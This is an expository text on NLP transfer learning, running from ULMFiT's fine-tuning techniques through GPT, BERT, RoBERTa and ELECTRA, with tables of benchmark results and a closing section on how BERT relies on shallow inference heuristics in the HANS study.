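The classifier cannot rely only on the LSTM's last hidden state, because the decisive words may be hundreds of words earlier. ULMFiT therefore joins three vectors, where max and mean are taken separately for each dimension over as many positions as fit in memory:

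h = [h_T; max(h₁, …, h_T); mean(h₁, …, h_T)]

The main risk in the third stage is catastrophic forgetting, where large updates for the new task erase what the network learned in pretraining. Very small updates avoid this but slow learning, and the classifier may overfit before it has adapted. ULMFiT uses three techniques to balance forgetting against slow learning and overfitting.

The first device gives each layer its own learning rate, the factor η that sets the size of each update. For the weights θ of layer l and the training loss J, an update is

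θˡ ← θˡ − ηˡ · ∂J/∂θˡ, with ηˡ⁻¹ = ηˡ / 2.6

If the top layer has a learning rate of 0.01, the layers below it get:

- 0.01 / 2.6 ≈ 0.0038
- 0.0038 / 2.6 ≈ 0.0015
- 0.0015 / 2.6 ≈ 0.00057

ULMFiT divides the learning rate by 2.6 at each lower layer, so three layers down the rate is about one eighteenth of the rate at the top. Howard and Ruder based this on Yosinski and colleagues' finding that lower layers are more general and should therefore need less change. They chose 2.6 because it worked well in practice.

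The second device, slanted triangular learning rates, varies the rate over time. It rises in a straight line for the first 10% of the updates and falls in a straight line for the rest. With a maximum of 0.01 and a lowest rate 32 times smaller, the rate at update t is

ηₜ = 0.01 · (1 + 31p) / 32

where p climbs from 0 to 1 during the rise and returns to 0 during the fall. In a run of 1,000 updates, the rate starts at 0.00031, peaks at 0.01 at update 100, is back to 0.0052 at update 550, and ends at 0.00031. The short rise is meant to bring the weights quickly to a suitable region, and the long fall to refine them there.

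Gradual unfreezing, the third device, is used only when training the classifier. Training begins with only the last layer unfrozen. After each pass through the data, the next layer down is unfrozen, until the whole network is being trained. Because the new output layers start with random weights, this also keeps their early errors from disturbing the layers below.

### Results and ablations

On IMDb, ULMFiT had a test error of 4.6%, compared with 8.2% for McCann and colleagues' system with CoVe and 5.9% for the two systems that shared the previous best result. ULMFiT reached 4.6% by averaging two classifiers, one built on a forward language model and one on a backward model. A single ULMFiT classifier had an error of 5.3%, which was still lower than the earlier systems' errors, but the improvement over the previous best was about half as large.

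One of the two systems at 5.9%, from *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), also started from a language model. The paper followed Dai and Le in pretraining an LSTM and found that this helped on every dataset tested. ULMFiT's lead on IMDb therefore reflects its particular method, including the Wikipedia stage, more than the value of pretraining a language model at all.

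Howard and Ruder tested five other datasets, with these error rates:

| Dataset | Training examples | Previous best | ULMFiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-6, types of question | 5,500 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| AG, news topics | 120,000 | 6.57 | 5.01 |
| DBpedia, encyclopedia topics | 560,000 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Yelp reviews, two classes | 560,000 | 2.64 | 2.16 |
| Yelp reviews, five grades | 650,000 | 30.58 | 29.98 |

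ULMFiT did best on all six datasets, though its lead on TREC-6, which has only 500 test questions, was just one or two questions. The ULMFiT paper's abstract reports an 18% to 24% reduction in error on the majority of datasets, but the paper's own figures support this for only three of the six: IMDb, AG and the two-class Yelp reviews.

The ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time, show where the improvement came from. They used single classifiers and held out a tenth of each training set for validation. Pretraining on Wikipedia lowered the error on TREC-6 from 10.67% to 5.69%. On AG, which has more than twenty times as many examples, it lowered the error only from 5.52% to 5.38%.

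Combining results from several of these experiments separates the two rounds of language modelling.

| Language modelling before the classifier | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |
| Wikipedia only | 6.99 | 6.38 | 6.09 |
| Target text only | 5.63 | 10.67 | 5.52 |
| Wikipedia, then target text | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

Howard and Ruder list the third row as ULMFiT without pretraining. It presumably kept the second stage, since a classifier trained from scratch had much higher error. If so, modelling the target text, as Dai and Le did, already gave most of the benefit on IMDb and AG, which have plenty of text. Pretraining on Wikipedia mattered far more on TREC-6, which consists of a few thousand single questions.

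The quality of the language model also mattered. Without its tuned dropout, error rose from 5.00% to 5.98% on IMDb and from 5.69% to 7.41% on TREC-6.

Howard and Ruder argued that researchers already had the idea of fine-tuning language models but did not know how to do it. Their comparison of ways to train the classifier only partly supports this.

| Classifier training | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
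| From scratch | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |
| Last layer only | 6.49 | 16.09 | 8.38 |
| All layers at once | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| All layers, a rate for each | 5.57 | 6.21 | 5.62 |
| Gradual unfreezing | 6.37 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Unfreezing, a rate for each layer | 5.39 | 5.86 | 6.04 |
| Unfreezing, slanted triangular rates | 5.04 | 6.02 | 5.35 |
| All three devices | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

Training only the last layer, much as Donahue and colleagues had done with images, was worse than training from scratch on two of the three datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning of all layers at once closed 62% of the gap between training from scratch and the full method on IMDb, 85% on TREC-6 and 70% on AG. ULMFiT's added techniques closed the rest, and the learning-rate schedule seems to have contributed more than gradual unfreezing, which by itself helped only on IMDb.

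Some of these differences are too small to interpret: on IMDb's validation set of 2,500 reviews, error rates of 5.04% and 5.00% differ by a single review. The techniques had a clearer effect on stability. With ordinary fine-tuning on IMDb, the error was lowest after the first pass through the data and then rose as the network overfitted, while ULMFiT's error stayed level or kept falling. Users of ordinary fine-tuning therefore have to stop training at the right moment, which is difficult when few labelled examples can be spared for validation. Later the same year, GPT fine-tuned a transformer successfully with a simpler procedure.

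### How many labels ULMFiT saves

The best-known claim about ULMFiT is that with 100 labelled examples it matches training from scratch on 100 times as many. On IMDb, this holds if the language model also trains on 50,000 unlabelled reviews in the second stage. When the second stage used only the text of the 100 labelled reviews, ULMFiT matched training from scratch on 10 times as many labelled examples.

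On AG, the factor was 20 without unlabelled text and 50 with 100,000 unlabelled news items. On TREC-6, unlabelled text made little difference because there is little of it and the questions are short.

The abstract mentions only the factor of 100, though the introduction gives both figures and the condition. Which factor applies depends on how much unlabeled text the user has. A company sorting customer emails probably has many thousands without labels, and having people label a hundred of them is cheap. Someone starting a new task with a hundred documents in total should expect something closer to the smaller factor, which reflects the savings from pretraining on Wikipedia. Both factors are measured against a network trained from scratch, and the savings would probably have been smaller if that network had started with pretrained word vectors.

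### Language modelling as the ImageNet of language

Ruder made the wider argument in *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, a 2018 essay for the online magazine The Gradient. He compared starting a network with word2vec vectors to starting an image network with only its edge detectors, whereas a pretrained language model also supplies the upper layers.

Drawing on the studies by Huh and by Yosinski, Ruder concluded that a counterpart to ImageNet needs millions of examples and has to represent the problems of the field broadly enough that features learned from it are useful elsewhere. Several language tasks had nearly enough examples or could reach that number if more were collected. SQuAD and SNLI had fewer than a million examples each, but English-French translation had 40 million sentence pairs.

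Datasets written for a purpose were less likely to meet the second condition, because annotators leave unintended clues. In SNLI, annotators often wrote contradictions by adding a negation, and a classifier given only the second sentence of each pair can label about 67% of the pairs correctly. A network may learn such shortcuts instead of anything general.

Language modelling needs no human annotation, and Ruder argued that it also requires a wide range of abilities. To continue "The service was poor, but the food was", a model has to predict an adjective that suits food and, because of the word *but*, is favourable. Training text is also available in many languages that lack labelled datasets. Ruder acknowledged some limits, including that most common-sense knowledge is hard to learn from text alone.

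Ruder also offered a tentative theoretical reason. Theory and experiments on learning many tasks at once suggest that features useful for enough tasks tend to be useful for new ones from the same field. Classifying ImageNet amounts to a thousand yes-or-no tasks, one per class, and predicting the next word to one task for every word in the vocabulary. Ruder presented this only as a way to think about the question, since nobody had a satisfactory theory of why either kind of pretraining transfers so well.

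The evidence that language modelling beats other pretraining tasks on raw text was mixed. Ruder noted that it does better than Skip-Thought and autoencoding on tests of syntax, even with less training data. In Dai and Le's experiments, the autoencoder was slightly better on both sets of film reviews, while the language model was slightly better at classifying newsgroup messages, with an error rate of 15.3% against the autoencoder's 15.6%. The case for next-word prediction rested more on the results of ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT, which all used it.

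Practitioners quickly took up the comparison. In *More Effective Transfer Learning for NLP*, written for the software company indico, May withdrew earlier advice to build simple classifiers on frozen embeddings and recommended fine-tuning instead. Indico had released a free tool for fine-tuning. In indico's tests, fine-tuning GPT beat a classifier on averaged GloVe vectors with as few as 100 labelled examples, though the fine-tuned model could process fewer than ten documents a second.

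### How far the analogy holds

The comparison with ImageNet fits how people used these models better than how the models learned. ImageNet pretraining is supervised, and a person had to judge each of its 1.28 million images. Its closest counterpart in language would be InferSent, which learned from the human labels of SNLI. Language modelling is more like the self-supervised tasks in vision that still performed worse than ImageNet pretraining when Huh and colleagues reviewed them. Language researchers had therefore adopted vision's practice of fine-tuning a shared network, but made it work with self-supervised pretraining, which was not yet competitive in vision.

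Vision researchers were also beginning to doubt how much ImageNet pretraining achieved. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained some object detectors from ImageNet weights and others from random weights. They used COCO, a dataset of 118,000 images, each with about seven labelled objects. They changed little else besides the length of training and the normalisation method, which keeps the values inside the network in a stable range. The table gives average precision for a detector with a 50-layer network.

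| Training updates on COCO | Random start | ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

Pretraining appears to add 3.5 points after the usual amount of training, but the difference disappears after three times as much, so pretraining had mainly saved time on the target task. The extra training is fair, He and colleagues argue, because the pretrained network had already gone through ImageNet about a hundred times, which most comparisons leave out.

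Pretraining helped more when labels were scarce. With 10,000 COCO images, the model trained from random initialization still caught up, scoring 25.9 against the pretrained model's 26.0. With 3,500 images it scored only 9.3 against 16.0, and with 1,000 images 3.5 against 9.9. On PASCAL, whose 15,000 training images contain fewer objects each, it remained five points behind however long it trained.

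ULMFiT's ablations show a similar pattern. Pretraining on Wikipedia gave a large benefit on the 5,500 questions of TREC-6 and almost no benefit on the 120,000 news items of AG. COCO is unusual among vision datasets because it has over 800,000 labelled objects, and few language tasks had that much supervision. The result from Kaiming He and colleagues is therefore less a warning about small text datasets than about any comparison in which the network without pretraining gets too little training time.

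Factors other than the size of the target dataset also matter. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* reports two small datasets with fine-grained classes on which fine-tuning gave no substantial benefit over training from a random start. COCO also requires models to locate objects precisely, and ImageNet's labels don't include locations. In He and colleagues' experiments, models trained from a random start scored 0.8 to 1.0 points higher than pretrained ones when the measure required tightly placed boxes.

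By 2021, vision researchers were in turn borrowing from NLP. *BEiT* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method of BERT, which learns by restoring hidden words. It divided each image into patches, converted the image into a sequence of discrete codes, hid some of the patches, and trained a transformer to predict the original image's codes. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) dropped the codes and predicted the missing pixels directly.

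Their method hides 75% of the patches at random, whereas BERT usually hides 15% of tokens. A missing word is often hard to guess without some grasp of the sentence, but a model can fill in a single missing patch by extending the colours and lines around it. Hiding most of the image makes this shortcut much less useful. A large encoder processes only the visible quarter, which makes pretraining about three times as fast. A small second network, needed only during pretraining, fills in the rest.

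A large transformer pretrained this way on ImageNet's images, without their labels, reached an average precision of 53.3 on COCO, compared with 49.3 for one pretrained with the labels. Fine-tuning was again important on ImageNet itself, where a linear classifier on the frozen network scored 73.5% and the fully fine-tuned network scored 84.9%.

He, Girshick and Dollár's result matters for interpreting the four-point lead on COCO. *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (2021) trained the same kind of detector for longer and included a strong model trained from random initialization. Supervised pretraining converged faster but ended with a lower score than random initialization, so it was a weak baseline for this task. Masking-based methods looked more promising, especially for larger models.

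Researchers had trained networks to fill in missing regions of images before BERT appeared, as He, Chen and colleagues point out, but convolutional networks had no convenient way to mark a patch as hidden, and the results lagged behind those in language. The vision transformer, which treats patches much as a language model treats tokens, removed that obstacle. In 2015, Dai and Le had also pretrained an LSTM to read small images one row of pixels at a time and predict the next row. This cut its classification error from 26.0% to 18.0%, still well above the error of the best convolutional networks of the time.

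## GPT and BERT as pretrained transformers

GPT and BERT, both from 2018, replaced ULMFiT's LSTM with a transformer and used a simpler fine-tuning procedure. GPT came from OpenAI, where a team had found a year earlier that a language model could learn to track sentiment without labels.

### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, started from Skip-Thought's weak results on reviews. They suspected that training on novels does little to teach a model to record exactly how a customer feels about a product, so they trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model is a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units, each holding one number in memory, and it predicts text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. One pass through the reviews took a month on four graphics processors.

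The team then froze the model and trained a linear classifier on its memory after it had read the last byte of each text. On the two-class film reviews that Kim used, the classifier scored 86.9%, compared with 81.5% for Kim's fine-tuned word vectors. On two-class SST it reached 91.8%. The previous best was 90.2%, from an ensemble of 30 models, and the classifier needed only a few hundred labelled sentences to beat it.

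Almost all of the useful information was in one unit. On IMDb, a threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When the researchers held the unit at a positive value, the model generated favourable reviews ("Best hammock ever!"), and when they held it at a negative value, the model generated mostly complaints.

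The model probably learned sentiment because it helps to predict the next characters of a review, but Radford and colleagues could not explain why it ended up in a single unit. The model was also narrow. On SICK's caption pairs, its correlation with human ratings was 0.792, compared with 0.858 for Skip-Thought. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, multiplying the labelled data by ten thousand raised its accuracy by little more than one point, to 95.2%, below the 95.6% of a linear classifier on short word sequences. Radford and colleagues suggested training on a wider mix of text.

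### How GPT works

GPT (Generative Pre-trained Transformer) learned from BooksCorpus, the collection of novels that Skip-Thought had used. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues chose it for *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* because books contain long stretches of continuous text. ELMo's news corpus is about the same size, but its sentences are shuffled, so a model cannot learn from it how one sentence leads to another.

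GPT is a decoder with 12 layers, 12 attention operations per layer and 768 numbers per token vector. It reads up to 512 tokens. If U is the sequence of one-hot codes for the tokens, the computation is

h₀ = U·Wₑ + Wₚ

hₗ = block(hₗ₋₁), for l = 1 to 12

P(next token) = softmax(h₁₂ · Wₑᵀ)

Wₑ is the table of token vectors, which the network reuses at the output, and Wₚ holds a learned vector for each position. After 100 passes through the books, perplexity was 18.4, which is not comparable with ELMo's perplexity because the two models use different vocabularies.

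For fine-tuning, the team added one linear layer, which computes the label y from the last token's vector. For a text x₁ to xₘ, training maximises

log P(y | x₁, …, xₘ) + 0.5 · Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

GPT's fine-tuning loss includes a second term, at half weight, for next-word prediction on the target task's text. ULMFiT did this training in a separate stage. GPT also didn't use ULMFiT's gradual unfreezing or separate learning rates for each layer. Three passes through the labelled data were enough to fine-tune GPT for most tasks.

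The linear layer accepts only one vector, but many tasks involve several texts. Instead of designing a network for each task, Radford and colleagues wrote each input as a single sequence, with special tokens to mark the start, the end and the boundary between parts:

- For entailment, the sequence contains the first sentence, a boundary token and the second sentence.
- For similarity, neither sentence naturally comes first, so GPT processes both orders and adds the two resulting vectors.
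- For multiple-choice questions, there is one sequence per answer, each with the passage, the question, a boundary token and that answer. The linear layer scores every sequence, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Attention in GPT's pretrained layers then compares the two sentences, since each token of the second can attend to every token of the first. A three-way entailment task adds 768 × 3 weights in the linear layer and 768 for each of three special tokens, a total of 4,608 new weights in a network of about 117 million.

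### What GPT gained from pretraining

GPT achieved the best result on 9 of the 12 datasets in the paper. The table shows results for some of them. The CoLA score is a correlation multiplied by 100.

| Task | Previous best | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze, choosing the right ending for a story | 77.6 | 86.5 |
| RACE, questions from school English exams | 53.3 | 59.0 |
| MultiNLI | 80.6 | 82.1 |
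| QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question | 82.3 | 88.1 |
| CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical | 35.0 | 45.4 |
| SST, two classes | 93.2 | 91.3 |
| RTE, entailment with 2,490 training examples | 61.7 | 56.0 |
| GLUE, overall score | 68.9 | 72.8 |

GPT's largest gain in accuracy was on Story Cloze, where pretraining on novels probably helped. On SST, it scored lower than a newer version of the byte-level LSTM. It also did badly on RTE, which has the same kind of question as MultiNLI but less than 1% as many examples, so pretraining alone had not removed the need for labels. The best earlier system on RTE had trained on several tasks at once, and Radford and colleagues expected GPT to benefit from this too.

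The team varied how many pretrained layers they transferred to MultiNLI and RACE to find out which layers mattered. Transferring the token vectors improved performance, and each further layer improved it more, with a total gain of up to 9% on MultiNLI. The upper layers were therefore useful beyond next-word prediction, at least when fine-tuning could adjust them.

The team also removed parts of the method one at a time. The average covers eight GLUE tasks.

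| Version | Average | CoLA | SST | MultiNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 74.7 | 45.4 | 91.3 | 81.8 | 56.0 |
| No pretraining | 59.9 | 18.9 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 53.8 |
| LSTM instead of transformer | 69.1 | 30.3 | 90.5 | 73.7 | 54.6 |
| No next-word prediction during fine-tuning | 75.0 | 47.9 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 54.4 |

Without pretraining, GPT's average score across eight tasks fell by 14.8 points. More than 40% of this loss came from one task, rating the similarity of two sentences, where the score dropped from 82.0 to 30.9. The average loss on the other seven tasks was about 9.5 points. Pretraining added only 2.2 points on RTE, a textual entailment task.

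Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the average score by 5.6 points. On MultiNLI, the pretrained LSTM even scored lower than a transformer that had not been pretrained. But the LSTM had only one layer, of 2,048 units, so the comparison reflects depth as well as the type of network.

The average score was slightly higher without the extra next-word term in the fine-tuning loss. The term improved scores on the three inference tasks and on duplicate question detection but lowered the other four. Radford and colleagues concluded that larger datasets benefit from it and smaller ones do not. But the term also raised the score on RTE, the smallest of the eight datasets, by 1.6 points.

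GPT could also perform some tasks to a limited degree before any fine-tuning. To classify a review, OpenAI's researchers added the word *very* to the end and compared the probabilities the model gave to *positive* and *negative* as the next word. They used similar methods for grammar, exam questions and ambiguous pronouns, and performance rose steadily during pretraining. The model had learned something about these tasks from novels alone, and OpenAI built on this in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

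### Why BERT hides words

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) objected in *BERT* that GPT computes a token's vector without using the text after it. This is a particular handicap on SQuAD, where whether a token begins the answer may depend on the words after it. Devlin and colleagues wanted a transformer in which every layer uses the text on both sides, but next-word prediction does not work in such a network.

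Suppose a network has to predict *bank* in "The bank was steep", and we let the second position attend to every word except its own. This works in the first layer, where the position's vector depends only on *The*, *was* and *steep*. But the first layer also adds information about *bank* to the vector for *was*. In the second layer, the second position attends to that vector and can recover the word it is supposed to predict. ELMo avoided this problem by keeping its two reading directions separate until the end.

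BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) removes the word from the input instead. Its pretraining selects 15% of the tokens at random and trains the network to restore them. In a text of 512 tokens, that is about 77. On average:

- 61 of them (80%) become a special mask token.
- 8 (10%) become a random token from the vocabulary.
- 8 (10%) stay as they are.

If M is the set of selected positions and x̃ the altered text, the loss is

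L = −(1/|M|) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x̃), where i runs over M

The other 435 tokens supply context but no predictions. BERT therefore learns from far fewer tokens per text than GPT, which predicts every one.

BERT's pretraining leaves some of the words to be predicted unchanged and replaces others with random tokens because the mask token never appears in the target tasks. If BERT only had to predict words at mask tokens, it could learn poor vectors for ordinary words. Since any visible word might be wrong or one that BERT has to predict, training requires a useful vector at every position.

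The exact mixture mattered little for fine-tuning. Accuracy on MultiNLI was 84.3% with masks alone and 84.2% with the standard mixture. The difference was clearer with frozen vectors, where F1 for named entity recognition was 94.0 with masks alone and 94.9 with the standard mixture.

Devlin and colleagues added a second pretraining task, next-sentence prediction, to teach BERT about relations between sentences. Each input contains two stretches of text, A and B. B follows A in the source half the time and otherwise comes from elsewhere in the corpus. BERT has to predict whether B follows A, and it reached 97% to 98% accuracy. The task may have been too easy, since a change of topic would often reveal the answer.

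### Fine-tuning BERT

BERT's input starts with a classification token, and a separator token follows each text. Each token's input vector is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token, its position and whether it belongs to A or B. For classification, a new linear layer reads the final vector of the classification token. For SQuAD, the only new weights are a start vector S and an end vector E. If Tᵢ is the final vector of token i, the probability that the answer starts there is

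P(start = i) = exp(S · Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S · Tⱼ)

BERT scores each token as the end of the answer in the same way, using the vector E instead of S. It then picks the span from token i to token j with the largest S · Tᵢ + E · Tⱼ, where j ≥ i. BERT needs none of the specialised layers in ELMo's SQuAD system.

BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, about the same size as GPT. BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. Both were pretrained on BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words in all, about four times as much text as GPT was trained on. Pretraining BERT-large took four days on 64 of Google's TPU chips, while fine-tuning took at most an hour on a single cloud TPU.

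The next table gives GLUE test scores. The average leaves out one of the nine tasks, on which no trained system had done better than a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

| System | MultiNLI | QNLI | CoLA | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with ELMo and attention | 76.4 | 79.8 | 36.0 | 56.8 | 71.0 |
| GPT | 82.1 | 87.4 | 45.4 | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| BERT-base | 84.6 | 90.5 | 52.1 | 66.4 | 79.6 |
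| BERT-large | 86.7 | 92.7 | 60.5 | 70.1 | 82.1 |

On the official GLUE leaderboard, which counts all nine tasks, BERT-large scored 80.5 and GPT scored 72.8. BERT-large scored 14 points higher than GPT on RTE. Fine-tuning BERT-large on small datasets was sometimes unstable, so its developers repeated the fine-tuning several times and kept the model that did best on the development set.

On SQuAD, a single BERT-large reached a test F1 of 91.8, compared with 85.8 for a published system that used ELMo. An ensemble of seven reached 93.2, above the human score of 91.2. Both had first trained on another question-answering dataset, which added at most 0.4 points. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage does not answer, BERT raised the best F1 from 78.0 to 83.1, still below the human score of 89.5.

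### Direction, size and fine-tuning

BERT-base differs from GPT in its pretraining text, pretraining tasks and reading direction. To separate the effects of these differences, Devlin and colleagues pretrained other versions of BERT on the same data as BERT-base and scored them all on development sets.

| Pretraining task | MultiNLI | QNLI | News paraphrases | SST | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
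| Masked words and next sentence | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Masked words only | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Next word, left to right | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| Next word, with an LSTM added for fine-tuning | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

The left-to-right model scored about the same as GPT on MultiNLI, although it was trained on four times as much text. BERT-base's lead on that benchmark therefore seems to come from its pretraining tasks and from reading in both directions. Reading direction made little difference to sentiment classification.

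The ten-point gap on SQuAD overstates the benefit of bidirectional pretraining. A left-to-right model scores each token as a possible start of the answer without information about later words. Adding a bidirectional LSTM on top, trained only on SQuAD, supplied that information and closed seven of the ten points. The remaining three points are a better estimate of what bidirectional pretraining contributed.

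Larger BERT models did better even on small datasets. On a news paraphrase task with only about 3,600 training examples, accuracy rose from 79.8% with three layers to 87.8% with 24. Perplexity on hidden words fell from 5.84 to 3.23 over the same range. A network of 340 million parameters would normally overfit so few examples, but almost all of its weights came from pretraining.

Devlin and colleagues also froze BERT-base and trained a new two-layer LSTM on its outputs, much as ELMo's users did with ELMo, to separate the benefit of the model from that of fine-tuning. They tested this on named entity recognition and measured F1 on the development set.

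| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| ELMo, frozen | 95.7 |
| BERT-base, frozen, input vectors only | 91.0 |
| BERT-base, frozen, last layer | 94.9 |
| BERT-base, frozen, last four layers joined | 96.1 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 96.4 |

Fine-tuning added only 0.3 points to the best frozen version, so nearly all of BERT's performance on this task came from pretraining. The main advantage of fine-tuning was simplicity, since the fine-tuned model needed an output layer but no LSTM. Frozen BERT beat ELMo by 0.4 points, and some of that gain may come from longer context, because the team gave BERT as much of each document as the data allowed. On the test set, fine-tuned BERT-large scored 92.8, slightly below the best earlier system's 93.1.

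### RoBERTa and longer training

Several groups soon reported models that beat BERT, usually with a new pretraining task and more data. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture and masked-word task but changed how they trained it, to see how much better BERT itself could be.

Some changes made little difference. The original program prepared ten masked copies of each text in advance, so BERT trained on each copy about four times in 40 passes. Choosing new masks for every pass raised F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from 78.3 to 78.7 but lowered MultiNLI accuracy from 84.3% to 84.0%.

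Next-sentence prediction turned out to be unnecessary. Without it, and with each input taken from a single document, MultiNLI accuracy rose from 84.0% to 84.7% and F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from 78.7 to 79.7. This contradicts Devlin and colleagues, who had found that removing the task hurt performance. Liu and colleagues suggest that the earlier test may have removed the task but kept its inputs, half of which join unrelated texts.

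The larger gains came from more training and more data. The table follows a model the size of BERT-large.

| Model | Text | Updates × texts per update | SQuAD 2.0 | MultiNLI | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 13 GB | 1,000,000 × 256 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa, BERT's text | 16 GB | 100,000 × 8,000 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 100,000 × 8,000 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
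| RoBERTa, longer | 160 GB | 300,000 × 8,000 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| RoBERTa, longest | 160 GB | 500,000 × 8,000 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |

The second row accounts for two thirds of the total gain on MultiNLI, even though it uses essentially the same books and Wikipedia articles as the first (the sizes differ because each group cleaned the text differently). But RoBERTa had also used more computing by then, having processed about 800 million sequences to BERT's 256 million, most of which were shorter. Ten times as much text added only 0.3 points at equal training length, and training five times longer added another 0.9. Even the longest run showed no sign of overfitting.

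BERT's designers had thus stopped training it well before it reached its potential. On most tasks, RoBERTa matched or beat XLNet, a model newer than BERT that predicts tokens in random order. Liu and colleagues concluded that many reported advances might have come more from data and training time than from a better pretraining task. T5's designers later compared pretraining tasks more systematically.

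### ELECTRA and learning from every token

BERT's task still has an obvious inefficiency, which is that 85% of the tokens contribute nothing to the loss. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, replaced it with a task that covers every token. A small masked language model, the generator, fills in the hidden words with plausible guesses. It might turn "The bank was steep and muddy" into "The road was steep and muddy". The main network reads the result and decides for each token whether it is original or a replacement. If D(t) is its estimated probability that token t is original, its loss is

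−Σₜ log D(t) over the original tokens − Σₜ log(1 − D(t)) over the replaced ones

If the generator guesses the right word, the token counts as original. Both networks train together, each on its own task. The generator works best at a quarter to half the size of the main network. After pretraining, Clark and colleagues discard the generator and fine-tune the main network the same way as BERT.

Clark and colleagues note that ELECTRA's training method resembles word2vec's negative sampling. But ELECTRA reads the whole context with a transformer, and a trained model generates its false words, so they are much harder to detect.

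To find out why the method works, they tested several tasks between BERT's and ELECTRA's, with models the size of BERT-base.

| Pretraining task | Share of tokens in the loss | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Restore masked tokens (BERT) | 15% | 82.2 |
| Restore tokens that the generator replaced | 15% | 82.4 |
| Detect replacements, at selected positions only | 15% | 82.4 |
| Restore the original token at every position | 100% | 84.3 |
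| Detect replacements at every position (ELECTRA) | 100% | 85.0 |

Removing the mask token gained 0.2 points. Training the model to detect replaced tokens did no better when the loss covered only 15% of tokens, but extending the loss to all tokens gained another 2.6 points. Most of ELECTRA's advantage therefore comes from learning at every position.

This matters most when computing is scarce. A version of ELECTRA with 14 million parameters, trained for four days on one graphics processor, scored 79.9 on GLUE. A BERT model of the same size, trained with the same amount of computing, scored 75.1, and GPT scored 78.8 with nearly 30 times as much. At the size of BERT-large, ELECTRA scored 89.0 with less than a quarter of the computing that RoBERTa used to score 88.9. Clark and colleagues trained ELECTRA on slightly different text from RoBERTa's, so that comparison is approximate.

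### What fine-tuned models learned about inference

Rising MultiNLI scores suggested that these models were getting better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether BERT was using simpler rules that happen to work on MultiNLI. They built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. A simple rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The table shows the accuracy of BERT-base on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning on MultiNLI, where it scored 84%.

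| Rule: the first sentence entails the second if … | Example where the rule fails | Accuracy where the rule works | Accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| it contains all the second sentence's words | *The doctor was paid by the actor* / *The doctor paid the actor* | 95% | 16% |
| it contains the second sentence as an unbroken string | *The doctor near the actor danced* / *The actor danced* | 99% | 4% |
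| it contains the second sentence as a grammatical unit | *If the artist slept, the actor ran* / *The artist slept* | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in *The doctor saw the lawyer* and *The lawyer saw the doctor*, BERT was never right. Three older models without this kind of pretraining did about as badly or worse in most cases.

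The HANS pairs are harder than MultiNLI's for people too. Crowd workers scored 76% on them, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did equally well whether or not the second sentence followed from the first, so their mistakes do not seem to come from these rules.

Training on MultiNLI encourages models to use the rules. In its training set, 2,158 pairs support the rule about shared words and only 261 contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. About half of the exceptions have a negation only in the first sentence, so a model can handle them with another shortcut.

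BERT seems to have had the grammatical information it needed for HANS, since it does well on subject-verb agreement tests, which require identifying a sentence's subject. But fine-tuning had not trained it to use that information. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rounded to 100% in every category.

Some of that improvement came from learning the templates. When the team left certain sentence types out of the added data, BERT scored 93% on one omitted type and 0% on another, passives. On a separate set of comparisons between objects, the added data raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Fewer examples can be enough to teach a single pattern. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020), adding at most 1,215 pairs brought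 BERT to 100% on subject-object swaps without changing its MultiNLI score.

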